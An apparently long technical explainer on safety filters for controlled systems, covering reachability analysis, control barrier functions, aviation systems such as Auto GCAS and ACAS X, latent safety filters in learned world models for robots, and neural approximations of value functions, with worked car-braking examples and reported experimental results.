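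The *unsafe set* consists of all states from which the car can no longer avoid failure. At 20 m/s it includes every distance under 40 m, and at 10 m/s every distance under 10 m. A filter that monitored only the failure set would act too late. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no rule now and still make a later catastrophe inevitable.

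### The safety Bellman equation

A program can compute the unsafe set from the failure set and the dynamics. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use the *safety Bellman equation*,

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here s is the state, a is the input and f(s, a) is the next state. The function l(s) is the current safety margin, which is negative only in the failure set. For the car, it is the distance to the wall. The second term is the best margin the controller can secure from the next state onward. V(s) is the smaller of the two, so it equals the lowest margin the system will have if the controller acts optimally from now on. The ordinary Bellman equation adds up costs, so an hour of safe driving could offset a brief crash.

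To solve the equation, the program starts with V = l and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. With time steps of one second and a speed of 20 m/s, the first round makes V negative for all distances under 17.5 m, because even a braking car covers 17.5 m in the first second. Further rounds raise this limit to 30, 37.5 and 40 m. The limit then stays at 40 m because the car has stopped after four seconds. The result is V = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. At 50 m and 20 m/s, V is 10, so the car can still stop 10 m short of the wall.

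V provides all three parts of a filter:

- **Monitor:** the state is unsafe if V(s) is negative.
- **Rescue policy:** choose the input with the highest V(f(s, a)), which for the car means full braking.
- **Switching rule:** let the controller act while V(s) is positive, and use the rescue policy otherwise.

The switching rule can fail if the time steps are long. With one-second steps, it lets the car coast at 50 m because V is 10, but a second later the car is at 30 m and V is −10. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes filters that first compute the next state under the proposed input and accept the input only if that state is safe. Such a filter rejects coasting at 50 m. Checking ten times a second nearly eliminates the problem, because coasting then lowers V by only 2 m per step.

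### Playing against the worst disturbance

The brakes may not always deliver 5 m/s². If a wet road can reduce them to 4, the stopping distance is 50 m. A filter that starts braking at 40 m would then let the car hit the wall at almost 9 m/s. Engineers can guard against this by adding an opponent to the equation, who chooses the disturbance w to make things as bad as possible:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }.

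The continuous-time version is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the solution of a partial differential equation describes the unsafe set, and they published a program that computes it. With x for the state and u for the input, the equation can take the form

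min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), l(x) − V } = 0,

where f is now the rate of change of the state. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which motion changes V, and the second term prevents V from exceeding the present margin. The program sets V = l at the end of the period and works backward in time.

Mitchell and colleagues applied this to two aircraft, where failure means coming within five miles of each other horizontally. The unsafe set extends many miles in front of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it. They checked their program on a pursuit game that has a state of three numbers and a known exact solution. They report that engineers had used results from this game in designing a collision alert system.

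The method is pessimistic in two ways. The opponent chooses w after seeing u, so any resulting error makes the unsafe set too large rather than too small. The opponent may also change w at any moment, even if w represents something constant. For example, the controller of a drone in a steady crosswind of unknown direction has to handle a wind that reverses whenever the drone leans into it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this can be too pessimistic for quantities that change slowly or not at all.

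The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of variables in the state. The 2005 program handled up to three variables interactively but was slow with four or five, so researchers now also approximate V with neural networks.

Another limitation is that the standard method assumes the controller knows the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) relaxes this assumption for a controller that is already fixed. It treats the error in the controller's state estimate as another move by the opponent. One test case is a taxiing aircraft whose neural network estimates its distance from the centreline using images from a wing camera.

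### Control barrier functions

Engineers can avoid computing V if they can write down a safe set themselves. A *control barrier function* h(x) is positive inside that set and zero on its edge. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −k h(x),

where k is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain that some earlier methods did not let h fall at all, which was stricter than necessary. Under that rule, the car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall.

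At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_proposed|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −k h(x).

The safety filter makes the smallest change to the proposed input that satisfies the inequality. For many vehicles and robots, the inequality is linear in the input u, so a computer can find this change quickly while the system runs.

For the car, h = d − v²/10 is a valid choice. If u is the acceleration towards the wall, the inequality becomes u ≤ 5(kh/v − 1). The table compares what this allows at 20 m/s, with k = 1 per second, to what is allowed by a filter that switches to full braking when V reaches zero.

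| Distance | Switching filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | Any input | Acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | Any input | No acceleration |
| 50 m | Any input | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | Full braking | Full braking |

The barrier filter intervenes earlier than a switching filter, but more gently. Hobbs and colleagues note that a switching filter can flip rapidly between the original controller and the rescue controller, which wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

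In this example h is the same as V, but usually the engineer has to find h without knowing V. The choice h = d − v²/6, which assumes weaker brakes, is valid but treats every distance under 67 m as unsafe. With h = d − v²/20, the inequality requires braking at 10 m/s² on the edge of the supposed safe set, which the car cannot do. The simplest choice, h = d, also fails, because its rate of change is −v, which does not depend directly on the brakes. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, name finding a valid h as the method's main difficulty when the dynamics are nonlinear and the inputs are limited. Computing the value function avoids this search and gives the largest possible safe set, but is feasible only for small enough systems.

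Barrier functions work well where the safe set is easy to describe. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people run their own code remotely on small wheeled robots, uses barrier functions to prevent collisions. Its staff could not check every submitted program in advance, so the filter treats each one as a black box and corrects its commands as the robots move.

### Preparing a rescue manoeuvre

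For another kind of filter, the engineer specifies a rescue manoeuvre, such as full braking, and a set of states in which the system can safely remain, such as standing still. At each step, the filter simulates applying the proposed input and then starting the rescue. It accepts the input if the simulated run avoids failure and ends in one of the safe states. This method needs neither V nor a barrier function for a large safe set.

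This requires only a short simulation, so it is often practical for systems too complex for a grid. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even the rescue manoeuvre can come from an unverified neural network. The filter checks each proposed rescue by simulation, and if a new one fails, it carries out the last one that passed.

The filter is overcautious if it intervenes when a different manoeuvre would still have worked later. One that can only brake intervenes 40 m from the wall, even if the driver could still steer around it at 30 m. According to Kim and colleagues, the filter can also be overcautious because it checks only what would happen if the rescue began almost immediately. If a car approaching a railway crossing drives on for a tenth of a second and then brakes, it will stop on the rails, so the filter brakes now. But driving on for three seconds before braking would take the car safely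 past the crossing. A method called gatekeeper also checks such later switching times. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the controller in charge wherever the simpler method, model predictive shielding, does, and it may do so in more states.

### Filters in aviation

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for fighter aircraft is a filter with a prepared rescue manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service on F-16s in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

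In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and reports that more than 600 aircraft have it. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated, which may explain the difference. According to AFRL, flying into the ground under control accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The F-35 received the system in 2019.

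The *ACAS X* family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems uses dynamic programming. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to TCAS II, which uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. The designers assigned probabilities to the movements of other aircraft and to pilots' reactions, and penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer calculated in advance which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each state, and the aircraft looks up that advice in a table. Standards bodies published the specification for airliners in 2018 and one for large drones in 2020. In simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced both collision risk and unnecessary alerts compared with TCAS II.

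ACAS X minimises an average cost, whereas Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is designed for the worst case. ACAS X can therefore give no alert when another aircraft could cause a collision but is very unlikely to do so. In an airliner, it is also not a full safety filter, because it normally advises the pilot instead of taking over the controls.

The case for using filters with learned flight controllers is based more on engineering arguments than on a long record. Aviation engineers call the approach *run-time assurance*. Commercial aviation requires a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and nobody can show that a neural network meets this requirement through test flights alone. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a filter is easier to verify because it does not assess how well the controller performs its task, and that engineers need not verify it again when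 they retrain the network. The standards organisation ASTM published its first standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft in 2017.

According to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), six modified F-16s in the US Air Force's VENOM programme now fly with autonomy software, but a human pilot commands the take-off and can override the software at any time.

### How much caution, and against what

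Critics of safety filters object that they intervene too often and protect only against the failures someone has listed. The designers of Auto GCAS took the first problem seriously. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

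They also ranked their goals in an unusual order, with "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Only three of the 20 sample requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list fall under the third goal. Others prevent the manoeuvre during landing or refuelling, or let the pilot interrupt it.

Auto GCAS therefore shows that a filter can be useful without constantly interfering. But it has advantages that many learned systems lack, including well-understood flight dynamics, a terrain map and a rescue manoeuvre that pilots already know. A filter that waits until the last moment has little room for error in its model, as in the wet road example. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, but it gives them less protection. The right balance depends on the application, since an unnecessary pull-up can ruin a fighter's mission, while a lift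 door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds.

The second objection is harder to answer. Auto GCAS prevents only collisions with the ground, so engineers developed a separate system, with nine possible manoeuvres, to prevent collisions between aircraft. Combining filters creates new problems because avoiding one failure can cause another. For instance, a drone that climbs to avoid the ground might enter forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues report that an integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both failures, but costs much more to develop than separate filters.

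Engineers can define most aviation failures in terms of position, speed and altitude. Failure is harder to define for the household robot in Nakamura and colleagues' example, which pulls up an open bag of sweets by the bottom. A spill can become certain before any sweets have left the bag, but nobody has a simple formula for the spill or the states that lead to it, so the researchers learn both from camera images.

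## Safety filters computed inside a learned world model

For the open bag of sweets, a world model trained on recordings can replace the missing equations of motion, and a classifier trained on labelled images can replace the missing formula for a spill. Nakamura and colleagues combined the two and solved the safety Bellman equation on the world model's latent states. The resulting *latent safety filter* works from camera images and can override any policy or human operator.

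### From camera images to an unsafe set

The method has four steps:

1. Train a world model, with latent state z, on recorded images and actions.
2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier l(z) that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones. It takes the place of a hand-written margin such as the distance to a wall.
3. Learn the value function V(z) and a rescue policy by reinforcement learning on runs that the world model predicts, which researchers call *imagined* runs. The real robot does not move during this step, so it spills nothing.
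4. While the robot works, predict the latent state to which the proposed action would lead. If V is above a small threshold there, carry out the action. Otherwise, use the rescue policy.

The third step, in which a neural network approximates V, requires a change to the equation, because the plain version has more than one solution. For example, a V that equals −100 everywhere satisfies it as long as l never falls below −100, so training could settle on a useless answer. The discounted version,

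V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(next z) },

has only one solution if γ is below one. The price is that distant failures count for less, so γ has to be close to one. If the model's predictions are random, the equation averages V over the possible next states. Unlike Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, it therefore doesn't guard against the worst of them.

### A vehicle, a cluttered table and a bag of sweets

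The first test used a simulated vehicle that drives at 1 m/s, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle. Its true state has three numbers, so a grid program could compute the exact unsafe set. The latent filter received only images and the vehicle's heading. Its world model had a latent state of 544 numbers and was trained on 2,000 trajectories of random steering.

The filter's monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984 on this vehicle. The score combines the share of "safe" classifications that were correct with the share of safe states that the monitor identified, and a perfect monitor scores 1. A filter trained in the same way on the true state scored 0.987. The latent filter classified about 1 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for the other filter. The latent filter's rescue policy kept the vehicle safe from 240 of 250 starting states in which escape was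 possible, and the policy with the true state did so from 246. Working from images therefore reduced performance only slightly here, where the recordings covered nearly every situation.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over, so a rule against contact would not have worked. In one failed run, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V had already turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

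Over 50 starting positions, the unfiltered policy knocked over a red block in 36 per cent of runs and the filtered policy in 20 per cent. Both lifted the green block safely in all their other runs. Some of this eight-run difference could be chance. A competing filter, which estimates the probability of failure, reduced this rate to 22 per cent only with a threshold so strict that the arm left 70 per cent of runs unfinished.

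The third test used a real arm and an open bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one, and labelled the images by hand. The world model was DINO-WM, with a latent state of 98,304 numbers. To get a policy that fails often, they trained one to imitate people lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, which the paper reports as a 63.6 per cent fall in failures. Three of the four spills with the filter lost a single sweet, whereas the unfiltered policy often emptied most of the bag.

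The filter also did not interfere with a good policy. A policy trained on careful lifts dropped one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it.

The filter worked with some unfamiliar bags but not others. When Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement known to cause a spill, the filter prevented it with bags of the same brand in two other colours, and also with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. The researchers suspect that the image encoder represented these bags as similar to the familiar ones, but that the predictor had never learned how stiffer bags move.

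### New constraints and a new robot

A filter of this kind protects against one fixed failure, so a new constraint requires retraining V. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with a picture while the robot is running. For a robot that sweeps a table, the picture might show objects lying where they should not be.

Instead of a classifier, the filter uses a measure of how similar the current latent state is to that of the constraint image. Raw latent states work poorly for this comparison, so a small extra network first maps them to numbers that reflect only what matters for the failure, such as the positions of objects. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, and V takes the constraint as a second input. The user sets the similarity threshold by labelling pairs of images as similar or different, which requires no retraining.

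On the simulated vehicle, the adaptable filter's monitor had an F1 score of 0.971 over 50 constraint pictures, and its rescue policy kept the vehicle safe from 92.4 per cent of the safe starting states. For a latent filter built for a single constraint, the figures were 0.980 and 90.8 per cent. The F1 scores are close because most states are safe, but the adaptable filter classified 8.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's share. Without the extra network, that share rose to 48 per cent.

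Agrawal and colleagues also recorded 30 sweeps in which a real robot arm pushed objects towards a forbidden region. With the filter on, the objects were too close to the region less than 2 per cent of the time. The method works only for constraint images like those in the training data, and the extra network needs recordings with the objects' locations marked. More recent papers study other ways to reuse a filter, such as with constraints given in words (*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, 2026) or on different robot bodies (*CrossSafe*, 2026).

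Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, applied latent filters to a Unitree G1, a 1.32 m tall walking robot. The filters override only the commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, while the robot's own controller moves its 29 joints. Li trained the filters in simulation and fine-tuned them on 157 recorded walks. In the test on the physical robot, a bin stood in its path in ten different arrangements, and without a filter the robot walked into the bin every time.

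| Sensors | Before fine-tuning: reached goal / collided | After fine-tuning: reached goal / collided |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2 / 8 | 4 / 5 |
| Laser scanner | 5 / 3 | 7 / 1 |
| Both | 6 / 2 | 8 / 1 |

The choice of sensor mattered more than the world model. Li also tried filters that judge the next latent state predicted by a world model. After fine-tuning, using the predicted state gave the camera filter one more success and one fewer collision in ten runs and left the other two filters' results unchanged. These filters learned V from simulator runs and recorded walks, not from imagined runs, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well imagined runs would train a filter for a humanoid.

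All these filters switch abruptly between the original policy and the rescue policy, which can spoil the task. A control barrier function would intervene more gently, but Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that the value functions from existing latent methods are unsuitable for this. A barrier filter needs the rate at which the safety margin is shrinking, but only the sign of the classifier's output has a clear meaning. Reinforcement learning that trains only on the rescue policy's actions also gives poor value estimates for the actions that the original policy proposes.

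### Escapes that exist only in the model

Even an exact solution for V would guarantee only that the robot avoids failure as well as it can "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. In practice there is no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and V all contain errors, and nobody has worked out how these errors combine.

Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the vehicle's world model only on driving straight and turning left, the filter marked states as unsafe if the only escape was a right turn.

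Gaps can also have the opposite, more dangerous effect. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which the vehicle never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the imagined vehicle jumped to a safe place elsewhere. The recordings contained no images of the vehicle there, so the model predicted one like those in its training data. Reinforcement learning searches for actions with a high predicted V, so it exploits such errors just as a planner does, and the filter then relies on an escape that does not exist.

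Their remedy, UNISafe, treats ignorance as a kind of failure. Several small networks, which start from different random weights, learn to predict the next latent state and how uncertain it is. If they all predict the same wide spread of outcomes, the future is noisy but familiar. If each predicts something different, the situation is probably new. The program measures only this disagreement, u, and replaces the safety margin with

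min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε is the largest disagreement allowed. V then becomes negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid either a known failure or an unfamiliar situation.

Making u depend on the step from one latent state to the next helps the filter recognise unsafe states. In a test where the vehicle's recordings contained no failures, UNISafe recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states. A version that judged only whether the predicted latent state looked unusual recognised 56 per cent, because a jump wrongly predicted by the world model ends in a state that looks ordinary.

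Seo and colleagues then had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with noise counted as ignorance | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

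UNISafe cut failures by ten points compared with the plain filter, but successes rose by only four because many of the avoided failures became unfinished runs. It also took control about five times as often. Separating ignorance from noise matters because counting both, as in the last row, prevented a few more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

The program sets ε from held-out recordings so that it rarely flags a familiar step as new. This limits false alarms but not the number of new situations it misses. The robot can also stop and ask for help if even the rescue action would lead somewhere unfamiliar.

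### When every predictor makes the same mistake

Disagreement among predictors is only an indirect sign of error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 ordinary drives and then added a slippery zone in which the vehicle moves 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's predictors had all learned the same ordinary motion, so their predictions still agreed, and u stayed below its threshold until the vehicle hit the obstacle.

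ACoFi, the method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), also failed. It raises its safety threshold when V disagrees with the value the Bellman equation gives for the same state. But V had been learned from the same wrong model, so the two agreed for several steps after the vehicle entered the zone.

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. Their filter repeats these steps:

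1. Encode the new camera image and measure how far the resulting latent state is from the one that the world model predicted a moment ago.
2. Turn the recent errors into a radius. This uses adaptive conformal inference, a feedback rule much like the one that keeps prediction intervals at their stated coverage.
3. Predict the next latent state under the proposed action, and search the ball of that radius around it for the lowest V.
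4. Override the action if this lowest V is below the threshold.

The filter is nearly as permissive as the plain one while the model predicts well, and becomes more restrictive when it doesn't. Calibration runs cap the radius, because a very large ball would include latent states that don't correspond to anything real. The search starts at this cap, when there are no errors yet to learn from. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately, and the rescue policy steered the vehicle clear.

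They also tested the filters on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, they replayed 40 throws with each of four filters, 20 that had originally missed and 20 that had succeeded, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the missed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many throws, but the plain filter and ACoFi rescued few. In the third condition, the world model received images ten frames old, or two thirds of a second at the arm's control rate, and the best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. The search roughly doubled the computing time, to 40 milliseconds per step, which was still fast enough for the arm's control loop.

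Testing on replayed movements favours a cautious filter, because the recording continues whatever the filter does. In a simulation where the policy reacted to what happened, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the timing or the images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often marked the situation as unfamiliar and the arm stalled. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter, though it left more runs unfinished than it had without the disturbance.

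The method comes with a weak theorem, which limits the share of steps at which the model's error exceeds the radius but not the number of failures. For a ten-second run with the real arm's settings, the theorem guarantees with at least 75 per cent probability that the error stays within the radius for at least 44 per cent of the steps. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter starts to intervene. Because the filter reacts to errors, it can't respond to a change that hasn't yet affected what the camera sees.

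### When safe and unsafe situations share a latent state

A world model can predict well and still omit something that matters for safety. Suppose its latent state does not record whether the road is wet. The car driving at 20 m/s towards a wall needs 40 m to stop on a dry road and 50 m on a wet one. At 45 m from the wall, it can stop in time only if the road is dry, but the filter receives the same latent state either way. The filter must therefore start braking at least 50 m from the wall even on dry roads, or risk a crash on wet ones. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that latent filters can produce unsafe behaviour when the latent state lacks such information.

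In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much unnecessary caution a filter must use because it relies on a latent state. They sort recorded actions with known outcomes into cells, each holding similar actions from similar latent states. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

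Suppose that 60 of 100 safe actions lie in such mixed cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the unsafe actions in these cells only by also refusing those 60 safe actions, but it need not refuse any other safe actions. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while accepting no unsafe action in the data. A real filter can distinguish between actions within a cell, so the overlap gives only an indication of the share it would refuse, not a strict minimum.

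Mootz and colleagues tested this on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze. A block somewhere in the maze appears only in the camera image. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. They compared latent states from three sources: the world model itself, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold so that it should accept at most 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

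| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Accepted among actions unsafe because of the block | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 37 per cent of all runs ended in a wall and 11 per cent at the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced these figures to 6 and 1 per cent without reducing the share of goals reached. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts, at most 1 per cent, mainly because they stopped the ball so often.

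The world model's encoder had left the block out of its latent state. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86 per cent of pairs. An encoder that learns to make its own next latent state predictable can do so without representing every object. Adding safety labels to its training changed little.

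The 2 per cent limit also hides this blind spot. The filter on the world model's latent state accepted 1.8 per cent of all unsafe actions, but 15 per cent of those that were unsafe because of the block. Walls caused most of the unsafe actions, so the overall rate stayed within the limit. The limit also applies only to random actions like those in the recordings, and a planner may propose different ones.

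The overlap depends on how many cells the latent states are divided into. With twice as many cells, it falls to 84–86 per cent for the world model and 37 per cent for the separate encoder, but the order stays the same. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discards, but not information that the sensors never recorded, such as whether a road that looks dry is actually wet.

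## What very high-dimensional states rule out, and what still works

Latent safety filters learn V by reinforcement learning because a table of its values would be too large to store for a state of 544 numbers, let alone 98,304. With 100 grid points per number and eight bytes per value, the table for a state of three numbers has a million entries and takes up 8 megabytes. For six numbers it has 10^12 entries and takes up 8 terabytes, and for twelve it has 10^24 entries and would exceed all the storage in the world. Bellman called this growth the *curse of dimensionality*. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels is a state of 49,152 numbers, so even a grid with two points per number, dark and bright, would have about 10^14,796 points.

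In practice, grid programs that solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation can handle states with only about six dimensions, according to *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025).

The difficulty depends on the form of the value function V as well as the size of the state. A linear-quadratic regulator has a simple formula for V, defined by a matrix. For a state of 49,152 numbers, that matrix has 1.2 billion distinct entries, which fit in the memory of one graphics processor. Engineers fall back on a grid when V could have any shape. This is usually the case in safety problems, because input limits and obstacle edges give V creases that no short formula describes.

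### Every state or a single path

A program that solves Bellman's equation on a grid has to cover every state the system might pass through, while one that uses Pontryagin's conditions follows a single trajectory. If a generator makes the 128 by 128 image in 50 steps, the Pontryagin program needs 50 states and 50 adjoints, or 4.9 million numbers. Doubling the number of pixels doubles this figure but squares the number of grid points.

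Gradient steering works on images because it follows the paths the generator takes. Adjoint Matching, for example, fits its control only at the unfinished images the generator produces, so it never needs V for the vast majority of possible pixel patterns. A good control is also enough, even if it isn't optimal, because the goal is only for steered images to score higher on average.

A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every starting state in a set. Without disturbances, a program can prove that one state is safe by finding a single escape path and simulating it. To prove that a state is unsafe, the program has to rule out every possible escape, and a gradient search that finds none may only have stopped at a local optimum. With disturbances, it is hard to prove that even one state is safe. If an opponent can push the system in one of two directions at each of 20 steps, the controller needs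 a response to each of about a million sequences of pushes.

Verifiers partly avoid the problem by fixing the controller and carrying a whole set of states forward, but their enclosures loosen over time.

Single paths can also help a program find V. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, compute trajectories that only just avoid failure. Such a trajectory touches the failure set without entering it, so at that moment the system moves along the set's edge. For the car that can brake at 5 m/s², this means it is standing still when it reaches the wall. Tracing its motion backward from there under full braking gives the boundary of the unsafe set, which includes speeds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s at distances of 2.5, 10, 22.5 and 40 m from the wall, respectively.

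For more complicated systems, the program finds many such end points, sets the adjoint at each to the gradient of the safety margin, and integrates Pontryagin's equations backward. It then trains a neural network on the resulting states to approximate V. Dallas and colleagues used this method to keep a racing car, whose state has eight numbers, within 3 m of the centre line of an oval track. They report that training converged faster and the filter failed less often than with uniformly drawn training points. The filter takes about 3 milliseconds to compute a correction.

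### Value functions learned from samples

Neural networks can replace the grid altogether. In 2018, Jiequn Han, Arnulf Jentzen and Weinan E used them to solve Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations with 100 state variables. Their method simulates random paths from one starting state and returns the value only there, so it is closer to the single-path methods than to solving the equation over the whole state space.

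A safety filter needs V over a whole region. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network that takes a state and a time and returns V. Training draws random states and times, measures how far the network violates the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training starts near the end of the period, where V is the current safety margin, and gradually works backward in time. Later studies use networks with about half a million weights, even for a state of 13 numbers.

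If the violation is zero everywhere, the network's output is exactly V. Training only makes the violation small at the sampled points, which is a weak signal. Feng and colleagues tried DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. A grid program solves this problem easily, but DeepReach converged to a physically impossible answer that classified far too many states as safe.

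To fix this, they give the network approximate values of V at some points. From a random state, a planner simulates 100 input sequences, keeps the one whose smallest safety margin over time is largest, and searches around it for ten rounds. The resulting margin is a lower bound on V, up to simulation error, because the best possible controller does at least as well. The network trains on both the equation and these margins, which serve as labels. Every 0.2 seconds of the backward progression, the planner makes new labels using what the network has already learned.

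Feng and colleagues check the result by sampling states and raising the threshold for calling a state safe until the threshold passes a statistical test. The table gives the share of all states that they could then certify as safe over periods of 1 to 1.2 seconds.

| System | Numbers in the state | DeepReach alone | With planned labels | Training time with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a fixed engine parameter | 0% | 24.6% | 0.1 hours |
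| Model racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% | 5 hours |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% | 3 hours |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% | 2.8 hours |

The true share is 26.2 per cent for the drone. The racing car needed more training time than the system with 40 numbers in its state, and ten times as many planned starting states as the quadrotor. Its tyres, its changes of driving mode and the shape of the track make V complicated, and that complexity mattered more than the size of the state.

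A network trained on 15 million labels alone certified only 43 per cent of the quadrotor's states, because even that many points lie far apart in 13 dimensions.

*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to spacecraft docking, where the controller has to reach a goal as well as avoid a collision. The full problem has a state of 13 numbers, and a grid with 51 points for each would need about 10^22 points. After 28 hours of training, the controller docked from 98.9 per cent of 10,000 random starts and collided from 0.6 per cent, taking 16 milliseconds to choose each input. On a shared set of 500 starts, neither DeepReach alone nor a planner without the learned V ever docked, and the planner collided in 27 per cent of runs. The simulations included no disturbances, and the target spacecraft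 did not tumble.

### What the learned value functions guarantee

The certificate in Feng and colleagues' experiments is statistical. With near-total confidence, at most 0.1 per cent of the certified states by volume lead to failure. But a robot doesn't visit states uniformly, so it could spend much of its time in that 0.1 per cent.

Measuring overlap by volume can also miss large errors. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the system with 40 numbers, for which a nearly exact solution is available for comparison. The method of Feng and colleagues scored 0.983 out of 1 for the overlap between the states it called safe and those its controller kept safe. But when the boundary of its safe set was drawn in 100 two-dimensional slices, it had the wrong number of curves in 72 and was missing in nine. These slices make up so little of the 40-dimensional space that the errors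 barely affect the overlap.

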